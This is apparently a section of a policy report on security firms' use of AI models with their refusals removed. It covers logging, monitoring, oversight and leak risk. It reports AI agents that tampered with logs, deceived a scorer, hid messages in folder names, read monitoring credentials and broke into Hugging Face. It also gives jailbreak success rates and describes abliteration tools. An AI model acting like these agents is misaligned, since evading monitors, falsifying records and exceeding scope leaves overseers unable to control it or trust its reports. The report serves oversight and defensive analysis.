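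A model can answer most soldiers' questions, such as how a weapon works, without tools or network access. Without them, it can still give a wrong or harmful answer, but it can't attack another computer.

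## Logging, monitoring and outside audit

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but staff still need to know what it did and who asked for it. A developer that hosts a model often keeps its own copy of conversations and checks them for misuse. An organisation that runs a model with its refusals removed on its own servers has only the records it chooses to keep, and outsiders rarely see them.

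### What a record must hold

If a testing firm's agent tries to log in to a server that the client doesn't own, an investigator has to establish who started the session, which engagement it was for, whether the tester asked for the attack or the agent chose the target, and whether any traffic got through.

Commercial tools already collect part of this. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* lists what its AI monitoring product stores, including the messages a model receives, its outputs, its tool calls and their results, and a hash that identifies the agent's version. The product gets this data from the customer's own software, so it misses anything the software doesn't send. The firm using the product also needs the details of the engagement and a separate record of network traffic.

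Here is an invented entry for a firm that has ten days to test an online shop.

| Part of the record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 October 2026, 14:32:08 UTC |
| User | Tester 2, logged in with a personal security key |
| Engagement | Shop test 41, 5–14 October, signed by the shop's head of IT |
| Permitted targets | The servers shop-test-1 and shop-test-2 |
| Model | GLM-5.3, abliterated in-house, third build, with the hash of the weights |
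| Settings | Standing instructions version 12, chat template version 4, two-hour limit |
| Prompt | "Check whether the patched checkout page still accepts last week's exploit" |
| Reasoning and output | Full text in the sealed store, item 88213 |
| Tool actions | Ran the exploit on shop-test-2, which rejected it; read a settings file; tried a password from that file on a backup server |
| Network traffic | 14 requests to shop-test-2; one to the hosting company's backup server, which the firewall blocked |
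| Response | Alert at 14:33; the duty manager stopped the run at 14:36 |
| Link to earlier records | Hash of the previous entry |

The prompt doesn't mention the backup server, and the agent found the password in a settings file, so the agent apparently chose the target itself. This matters to the tester, whose guilt under British law may depend on what they knew. If the firm had kept only network traffic logs, the tester would look as responsible as someone who had typed in the server's address.

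The log entry includes a hash because the name "GLM-5.3" could refer to many altered copies. With the hash, an investigator can find the right copy and rerun the session, although the model may answer differently.

The network record should include the content of requests as well as their destinations. OpenAI found that its agents had passed messages to each other through folder names in the company's package store. A list of destinations would have shown only visits to an approved service. Each session also needs its own login so that investigators can tell which agent did what. OpenAI's agents did not have separate logins for each session.

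### Why an open-weight model records nothing by itself

A model runs inside a separate program, which records prompts and answers only if somebody has set it up to do so. Ollama, which makes a popular program for running models locally, states in its *Privacy Policy* that it has no access to prompts or responses that users process on their own devices. This helps protect client confidentiality, but it also means Ollama would have no prompts or responses to give an investigator.

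The organisation therefore has to log what passes between the user and the model. Users connect to a gateway, which logs each prompt before passing it on and each answer before returning it. The model's server accepts connections only from the gateway, so nobody can bypass it. A similar service runs the agent's tools and logs each command, while a firewall outside the sandbox records traffic. These records don't rely on the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. In the British institute's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

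The gateway also needs a rule for when logging fails. The safest rule is to stop serving requests, since otherwise a user could disable the log and keep using the model. A team that can't interrupt its work during an incident could set up a second log in advance.

### Keeping the log out of reach

Both people and AI agents have reasons to alter logs. Joshua Schulte deleted hundreds of log files at the CIA. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents taking OpenAI's hacking test tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

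That is reassuring about those logs, but on 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A monitoring system is poorly protected if its credentials are stored with those for other systems.

A safer arrangement puts the log on a separate system with its own passwords. The gateway can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The people who run the model don't administer the log, and neither do the testers or their managers.

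Chaining log entries makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone edits or deletes an entry, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its client or auditor. The outsider can later use that hash to check that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries, and it doesn't reveal what they contain.

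### Recording without creating a new target

A complete log is dangerous to keep, and a thief might well prefer it to the model, because it may contain working exploits, clients' passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws.

A firm can split its logs into an index and a sealed store. The index records the time, user, engagement, model version, targets and any alerts, and reviewers can search it freely. The store holds the prompts, outputs and tool results, encrypted with a different key for each engagement. Opening the store takes two people and creates its own log entry. When the agreed retention period ends, the firm destroys that engagement's key, which makes every copy of the contents unreadable, including backups.

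Passwords need extra care. The system can replace each one with a code calculated from the password and a secret key. The same password always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that an agent used the same password on two servers without learning the password itself.

The hardest choice is how long to keep the contents. Clients will usually want them deleted early, but misuse can take a long time to discover. Irregular's accidental attacks went unnoticed for up to about seven months, and the CIA learned of Schulte's theft after about a year. In August, Anthropic found an attack from January by searching transcripts it had kept. Thirty days is therefore too short for the index, which the firm could reasonably keep for two years. It might keep the contents until the client has fixed the flaws, and for a few months afterwards in case of complaints. Once the contents are deleted,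 the index would still show who had used the model against which server, but not exactly what the model wrote. If the firm suspects an incident, it should pause deletion immediately.

#### What Abliteration.ai keeps

Abliteration.ai, the company that rents out altered models, takes the opposite approach and keeps few records. *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* states that by default the company stores the token count and time of each request, error codes and billing information. It doesn't store prompts, answers, images or conversation histories. If a customer's employee used the service to attack someone, the company could probably tell when and how much they had used it, but not what they had asked for.

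Customers can buy audit logging as part of the company's filter. The *Pricing* page lists the cheapest plan at $600 a month, with audit logs kept for 30 days. The paid log leaves out the text but, according to *Policy Gateway Security & Privacy*, can include the user, the project, the model, the filter's decision and the reason for it. The user's name is whatever the customer's software sends, so it is only as reliable as the customer's own login system.

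*LLMs for Security Teams* promises "audit trails your enterprise clients will accept". A client might accept them as evidence that the firm had a policy and applied it, but they wouldn't show what the model had written about the client's servers. The home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, could mislead buyers about what the trails contain, because its sample feed of decisions displays the text of each request.

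Customers can solve the problem by recording prompts and answers in their own software. They then have to protect the sensitive data themselves, but for a security firm that is better than having no record of what it did for a client.

### Reading the log afterwards

Few organisations have time to read every session, so many will be tempted to review a random sample. If a firm reviews 5% of its sessions and an employee misuses the model in one, the firm has a 5% chance of reviewing that session. If the employee misuses it in ten sessions, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The chance doesn't reach 95% until the employee has misused the model in 59 sessions.

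These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises misuse. If the reviewer spots it only four times in five, the chance of catching the ten-session misuse falls to about a third. Even a perfect reviewer would have to read about 21% of all sessions to have a 90% chance of catching the ten-session misuse, and 90% of all sessions to have the same chance of catching the one-session misuse.

Serious misuse may well take only one session, since an employee needs to steal just one good exploit. The firm should therefore spend most of its review time on sessions that look unusual. Warning signs include a blocked connection, a target outside the engagement, work outside the agreed dates, an exploit copied to a new place and a gap in the log. Reviewers can find most of these from the index, so they have to open the sealed contents only for the sessions they select.

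Suppose the firm has 1,000 sessions a month and time to review 50. The reviewer checks the 40 sessions that show warning signs and chooses another ten at random from the rest. If 70% of misuse shows a warning sign, the firm has about a 70% chance of catching a one-session misuse, compared with 5% if it chose all 50 sessions at random. The 70% is an assumption, but this method would match a purely random review even if only 4% of misuse showed a warning sign. The ten random sessions are still worth keeping because employees who know the warning signs can avoid them.

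### Monitoring that can stop a run

Reviewing logs after an attack can explain it and may deter the next one, but comes too late to stop it. A live monitor follows the agent's activity as it happens and can halt it or alert someone who can. GovConExec reports that official guidance on AI agents treats both auditability and real-time monitoring as foundational requirements.

#### OpenAI's commitments

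After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting) and tool use. The monitors look for signs of behaviour such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI had previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents, but now aims to monitor every internal job in which a model has tools.

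OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

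OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. But the estimate is the company's own, made after it knew what to look for, and it assumes staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June, on-call staff had an alert and still advised against stopping the run. The pause rule, which now requires staff to stop a run if they aren't sure what they are looking at, is therefore probably a bigger improvement than the faster alert.

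A monitor that only alerts people can be too slow. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later the file had exposed confidential settings, and by 05:04 working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board. This took 29 minutes, less than OpenAI's target for sending the first notification.

A check that runs before each risky action avoids this delay. OpenAI's coding product has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested. In a penetration test, that question should go to a manager rather than the tester.

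#### Live monitoring at a smaller organisation

A testing firm can start with simple rules that need no AI, such as a firewall rule that ends a session when an agent tries to reach an address outside the test's scope. If the firm runs an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, it can also read all of that reasoning, as OpenAI does with its own models. The firm should check that its monitoring model will read attack code, because cyber safeguards interfered with METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident.

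Customers of Abliteration.ai can use its filter as a live monitor. *Policy Gateway* describes an automatic rollback that they can set to suspend a policy temporarily if the share of refused or escalated requests rises sharply. This protects honest users from a badly written rule. But a hijacked agent that keeps making forbidden requests could cause the same rise and switch off the rule that was blocking it, so a security team should disable the feature for any rule about scope.

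### Governments

#### The United States

The main US policy is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. It replaced NSM-25, the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, and its associated guidance. The framework issued with NSM-25 had called on agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses of AI.

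NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. An agency that ran a model with its refusals removed and kept no records would struggle to meet that standard. But the memorandum doesn't specify what to log, how long to keep the logs or who should review them. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a governance policy with reporting requirements, and set the same deadline for a classified annex. Older rules also remain relevant, such as the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which applies the department's existing security framework to AI systems and covers monitoring.

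The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. This protects soldiers from losing a model during an operation, but it also prevents a developer that discovers misuse from cutting off access on its own.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz broadly support keeping accountability with commanders and agency heads. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official,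 sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs within federal agencies, can demand records, including classified ones. The defence secretary can block some of their investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. The congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, but these are a poor substitute for records, as illustrated by the dispute over what the NSA's director told Senator Warner about Mythos.

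Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. An earlier report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined how agencies buy AI. Audits like these can reveal that a department ignores its own rules, but they are unlikely to uncover one analyst's misuse of a model. An inspector would need the agency's session logs to find that, so the agency would have to keep them.

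#### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. If a contractor also uses the same model for a bank, the exclusion doesn't cover that work. Even where the Act applies, its detailed logging duties are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and penetration testing isn't on the list. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which is a sensible minimum for testing firms too.

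Britain relies mainly on existing institutions and internal rules. The Ministry of Defence's AI directive, JSP 936, makes senior officials responsible for how their organisations use AI. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can ask for secret material, but ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports.

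The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the agencies' use of hacking powers. If an agency used a model without refusals to break into a suspect's phone, the Commissioner's office could examine the warrant and how the agency carried it out. The office would normally have no such role in a red-team test of the government's own network, because the owner has consented and no warrant is needed.

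### Companies

A client is the outsider best able to check a testing firm. Its contract can give it the right to inspect the firm's records, and its own systems log the traffic that reaches them. If the client's log shows an attack by the firm that is missing from the firm's log, the firm's log is incomplete. This comparison can't detect attacks on anyone else, however. The firm also can't show one client its whole log without exposing its other clients. If it keeps a separate sealed log for each engagement, it can share only the relevant one.

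Insurers usually ask about security controls before issuing a policy and investigate after a claim. A firm that wrongly says it logs all use of its model could lose its cover. This gives firms a financial reason to be honest, but an insurer may not look at the logs until something has gone wrong.

Reporting rules also depend on harm. Under EU data-protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. American listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material to investors. Neither rule would normally apply to the blocked login attempt in the sample entry, even though a near miss like that is a valuable warning.

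### What no outsider checks

No outside body routinely checks whether a company's model without refusals stays within authorised targets, whether its logs are complete or who has access to it. In national security work, inspectors and legislators have the power to ask about these things, but the agency running the model creates and holds the records.

The company involved set limits on even the most thorough outside review of an AI incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's servers on 19 July. For the period reviewed, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report.

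The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR now wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

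A small firm with an abliterated model could give an auditor the weights, but probably not the original developer's training data. It could still pay the auditor to choose sessions without warning, compare them with the firewall's records and check the hash chain for breaks.

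## Whether internal use helps dangerous capability spread

A security team could contain its model, log everything and still make other people less safe if what it builds ends up with criminals. The added danger, usually called marginal risk, depends on what the criminals would gain beyond what they can already get for free. They would gain little from a leaked copy of GLM-5.3 that the team had only abliterated, since anyone can download such a model, but they could gain more if the team had also trained it on exploits it has never published.

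### What is already public

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July, counting models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The May and July figures count slightly different things, so they don't reliably show growth over the summer, but the rise since 2024 is clear. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 repositories on the site, also found that the number of such models was growing.

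There are fewer useful attack tools than entries, because uploaders choose their own tags and many entries are probably small models or repackaged copies of the same few large ones. But some entries are strong models. An uploader called Audnai offers an abliterated GLM-5.3 and says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another, dealignai, says its version has produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a person types. Both claims are advertising, so buyers and regulators have reason to be somewhat sceptical of them.

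If Hugging Face deleted all of these models, people could make them again. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study that the university led with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The team built TamperBench, a standard set of attacks that modify a model to defeat its safeguards, and tried it on 21 popular open-weight models. The attacks defeated the safeguards on all 21, but this does not show how much a criminal would gain from a modified model.

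Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, came closer to measuring the gain. Its pilot benchmark put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no trick to get round a refusal. The graders judged that about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web. Changing the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, while keeping the technical content the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

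Two of the 27 models had been altered to remove their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The overall compliance rate of one-third is more informative about marginal risk, though figures like 89% and 100% are quoted most often. If every model answered about the same number of questions, the two altered models could account for only about seven of those 33 percentage points, so most of the harmful help came from unaltered models.

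The benchmark covers terrorism, where the information itself is dangerous. For hacking, the best public test is by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who measured GLM-5.3's ability to attack separately from its willingness. It succeeded in 12% of its attempts to exploit known browser flaws. To test its willingness, they placed it in a simulated world and tried three ways to get around its refusals, running each variant 50 times. Vonk gives the results.

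| Method | Share of attempts in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|
| Telling the model it is taking part in a red-team exercise | 64% |
| Writing the start of its reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92% |
| Abliteration | 100% |

Full compliance would not raise the 12% to 100%, because an abliterated GLM-5.3 will try every attack but still fail in most of its attempts on a hard target. In the first row, a simple lie already worked about two times in three, so abliteration saves an attacker only some effort and some retries.

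The same researchers also worked with the models by hand. Over a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a full exploit chain around a Chrome bug that was already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An expert chose the target and guided the work in each case, so a beginner might not have done as well.

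### Whether attackers have made use of it

Criminals know about these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to manage teams of hacking agents much as programmers manage coding agents. He stresses that they can do so with no provider watching. Criminals had already used hosted models for parts of this work, but the provider of a hosted model can at least notice and ban them.

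Actual attacks are harder to find. According to Blog Donweb, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. His point fairly challenges the more alarming predictions, but by then the model's weights had been public for less than six weeks. Victims also seldom learn which model wrote the code used against them, because an attacker who runs a model privately has no account that a provider could trace.

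Happe and colleagues reviewed the misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work such as writing phishing messages and debugging malware. They also cite two cases from 2026 that are more worrying. In July, JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation that a model carried out entirely by itself, and somebody used an open-source agent to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. It isn't clear that either attack needed a model without refusals.

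Some evidence about ability was also reassuring at first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July, it failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 came out a month later and did much better than Kimi K3.

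Some people conclude that restricting any single model is now pointless, and that view has become more plausible since June, at least for Mythos Preview, although developers' newest restricted models have also advanced. Uren (2026) made roughly that argument in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but it was premature because the strongest example then, GLM-5.2, was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

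Z.ai's own figures show that GLM-5.3 still trails Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so the gap had widened. An attacker who obtained the weights of Mythos 5 would therefore still gain capability that no free model offers.

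### A rough calculation

One way to estimate marginal risk is to multiply three quantities:

marginal risk = chance of a leak × advantage over free equivalents × time until free equivalents catch up

The example below uses invented numbers. The advantage runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means an attacker could download something just as good.

| | Stripped public model | Model trained on private exploits |
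|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak in a year | 20% | 2% |
| Advantage over free equivalents | 1 | 30 |
| Months until free equivalents catch up | 0.5 | 6 |
| Marginal risk | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The first firm is careless and has a one in five chance of leaking its model. A leak would add little risk, because it would only save a thief the trouble of finding or making another copy. The second firm has a one in 50 chance of a leak, but its marginal risk is 36 times as high. It would have to cut that chance to about one in 1,800 to match the first firm's marginal risk through security alone.

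The half month, if anything, overstates the thief's advantage. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If an identical copy is already public, the thief gains no advantage, and a leak would add nothing even if it were certain to happen.

#### How long an advantage lasts

The six-month figure is invented but realistic. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

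AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. AISI also warned that open models might not reproduce the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit tests within about five months, and CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models overall.

A four-month gap can still mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's own tests on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%. A firm working out its marginal risk should therefore consider both how far ahead its model is and how long the lead will last. Even a short lead could do a lot of damage if it coincided with a major attack.

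A model trained on private exploits might also become outdated at a different rate from a general one. No public developer has those exploits, so the next open model may not learn the same techniques. But if the software's makers fix the flaws, much of the training loses its value at once. A new general model might also be better at finding flaws than the privately trained one.

#### What the formula leaves out

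The result measures how much extra ability could reach attackers, and for how long. It doesn't measure harm, which also depends on who gets the model. A model file sold secretly to one government may never be counted, yet it may do more damage than a file posted on a forum for thousands of people, few of whom can run it.

The formula also treats the advantage as constant until it disappears. If the advantage shrank steadily instead, both results would halve, but the second firm's risk would still be 36 times the first's. A bigger problem is that people can't estimate the chance of a leak with any precision, since organisations rarely disclose thefts they could hide. The calculation is best for comparing two models in the same organisation, where the errors are likely to be similar.

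### How capability could get out

#### Leaked weights

Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The Mistral case is closer to a security firm's situation, because the leak came from an organisation that had the model for its own use. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a file. A firm can watermark its own weights too, although a determined thief may be able to remove the mark.

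There is no publicly known leak of the weights of a security team's altered model. Such a leak would have almost no effect if the model were an ordinary abliterated one, but it could matter a lot if the model had private training. The possibility is worth taking seriously because insiders at the CIA and Trenchant have stolen hacking tools.

Customers of a reduced-refusal model don't hold its weights, so they can leak only access to it. A stolen login might give an attacker a large advantage, but the developer can revoke the login, which could cut the last term of the formula from months to days.

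#### Leaked training data and attack tools

There is much better evidence for insider theft, though it comes from before AI was involved. Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams both took hacking tools from their employers, who only found out later. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its exploits adds to the danger, because it first has to gather, clean and label them. This creates an organised collection of working attacks that a thief could use without any AI.

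For most firms, the training set therefore deserves more protection than the model. A firm can also shrink the set by leaving out fresh exploits. Old exploits for flaws that everybody has fixed may teach a model nearly as much about method, and they would be far less useful to a thief. Nobody seems to have tested how much ability a model would lose if it were trained only on old exploits, but a firm could do so cheaply.

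#### Published models and methods

Published work can spread without a leak, so the first term of the formula becomes 1. The spread of abliteration is the clearest example in the field. Arditi and colleagues published the underlying finding in 2024, others turned it into a procedure, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann then built Heretic, which automates it.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that its method makes it slightly easier to remove refusals from an open model, and puts the cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. The paper argues that this doesn't change the overall risk much because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had done so in 2023, cutting the refusal rate of a Llama 2 model of the same size to about 1% for less than $200.

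In hindsight, money was only part of the obstacle, because fine-tuning also takes a set of examples and some skill. Heretic needs only one command. The number of stripped models on Hugging Face rose about tenfold in the two years after the paper. Some of that growth must come from better open models and more users, but a good deal of it probably comes from the convenience of the new method.

Asked about this now, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Weidmann, who has no such doubts, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". That description is reasonable for a chat model on a laptop, but it fits badly with an agent that has attack tools and a network connection, because the agent also carries out requests.

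A security team faces the same decision when it writes up its work. A paper that reports how far abliteration damaged a military model helps other defenders and gives attackers little, since the technique is public. Publishing the altered weights is harder to justify if they contain new skills. Happe and colleagues suggest that a review board could assess research on high-consequence hacking ability before publication, as happens with some biological research. They also note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits how many people can misuse a published result, while an existing model costs very little to run.

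#### Staff who leave

Departing employees take knowledge with them that access controls cannot recover. Three former members of the US intelligence agencies and military went to work for a company in the United Arab Emirates, where they helped to build systems for breaking into phones. In September 2021 they agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle criminal charges. Under American law they needed a licence to export their expertise, even though they were not accused of taking any files.

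There is no comparable public case about AI models. Knowing how to abliterate a model is worth little to a new employer, who could download Heretic. Knowing how to train a model to build exploits is worth more, especially knowing which practice tasks help and which waste money. Z.ai reached GLM-5.3's level partly by training on such tasks, so other developers are learning the same lessons without hiring another organisation's staff. Like the advantage of having the weights, the advantage of this knowledge probably fades within months.

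#### Demand that keeps open services running

A security firm that rents a model with its refusals removed may help criminals even if nothing leaks from the firm. Abliteration.ai sells to red teams, and SC Media reported when the service launched that it had no robust identity checks. Security firms' fees therefore help fund a service that criminals can also use.

How much difference this makes depends on how much of the company's income comes from security firms, which the company has not published. If they provide most of it, they could insist on identity checks and would probably get them, but the service could carry on without their business if they provide little. These payments are the only way an ordinary stripped model, with no private training, could have a real marginal effect. A security firm can avoid contributing by running its own copy or by renting only from a host that verifies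 its customers.

### What happened with earlier hacking tools

People have had a similar argument about hacking tools for decades. Security teams need realistic attack tools, but criminals can use the same tools. Three well-known cases had very different results.

#### The Shadow Brokers

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows and could spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

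In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Europol, and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. NotPetya followed in June, also using EternalBlue. The White House put the cost of NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

This leak scores very high on the formula because nothing like EternalBlue was freely available beforehand, and unpatched machines stayed exposed for a long time. The case also suggests that using a tool can let others copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some of the same tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. A red team takes a smaller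 risk of the same kind when it uses a new exploit on a client's live network, because a real intruder might be watching.

#### FireEye

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that state-backed attackers had stolen its red-team tools. None of the tools exploited a previously unknown flaw, and many resembled tools that anyone could download. FireEye immediately published a list of the known flaws to fix first and more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules to help other companies detect the stolen tools. No major wave of attacks using the tools followed.

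The stolen material offered little advantage and the response was quick, both of which reduced the danger. Luck may also have played a part, since the thieves were probably spies with other priorities. An organisation that trains a model on private exploits could prepare for a similarly quick response by listing, before any leak, the flaws its training data covers and whom to warn about each.

#### Cobalt Strike

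Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that imitates an intruder who has already got into a network. Its maker, now called Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals used pirated copies. By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with those copies to 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries.

Microsoft and Fortra then got an American court order to disrupt servers running illegal copies. In 2024, police in several countries got nearly 600 such servers taken offline. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. Enforcement worked fairly well, but it came about ten years after the product's release, and in the meantime criminals benefited from a tool whose development defenders had paid for. This is the best precedent for the worry that defenders' demand helps dangerous capability spread.

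#### Where the comparison fails

FireEye's countermeasures worked because a stolen tool leaves recognisable traces. A leaked model can write a different exploit each time, so no list of rules would cover everything it might produce. A software update made EternalBlue useless on each machine that installed it, but a leaked model would remain useful after such an update because it can look for other flaws.

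Happe and colleagues compare AI agents with Metasploit, an older free tool that packages known exploits. Metasploit let many more people launch attacks, but its set of exploits was fixed and the user chose the targets. An agent can choose its own methods and sometimes its own targets, and its user needs less skill. They argue that each earlier tool loosened one of these limits but left the others in place.

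Other differences make a leaked model less dangerous than the old cases imply. Pirated Cobalt Strike stayed useful for a decade, but today's leading model may be behind a free one by next summer. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware, which deters casual users, although they can rent it. Free alternatives are also far better than they were in 2017, when nobody could download a substitute for EternalBlue. Anyone who wants an abliterated GLM-5.3 can now get one without a firm's leaked copy.

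The theft of FireEye's tools is therefore the nearest comparison for an ordinary stripped model, since the thieves gained little that they couldn't have found elsewhere. A model trained on unpublished exploits is closer to the NSA's tools. Its danger would depend mainly on how many of the underlying flaws were still unpatched.

### Remedies and what they cost defenders

#### Takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". But Audnai's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 was still there in November, though users had to accept conditions to access it. Models that other uploaders openly advertised for attack work were also still there. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about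 the difference in treatment.

A rule based on what a model is "designed" for is easy to evade, because the uploader can rename the model without changing the file. It is also a poor guide to danger, because a GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed and a dull name can do the same things as the banned version.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove models' refusals on their own, but he objects to mass distribution and calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, also considers abliterated models a problem, though his company sells protection against attacks. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar case for withdrawing dangerous models in general. A platform can't recall the copies people already have, but ending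 downloads can slow the spread.

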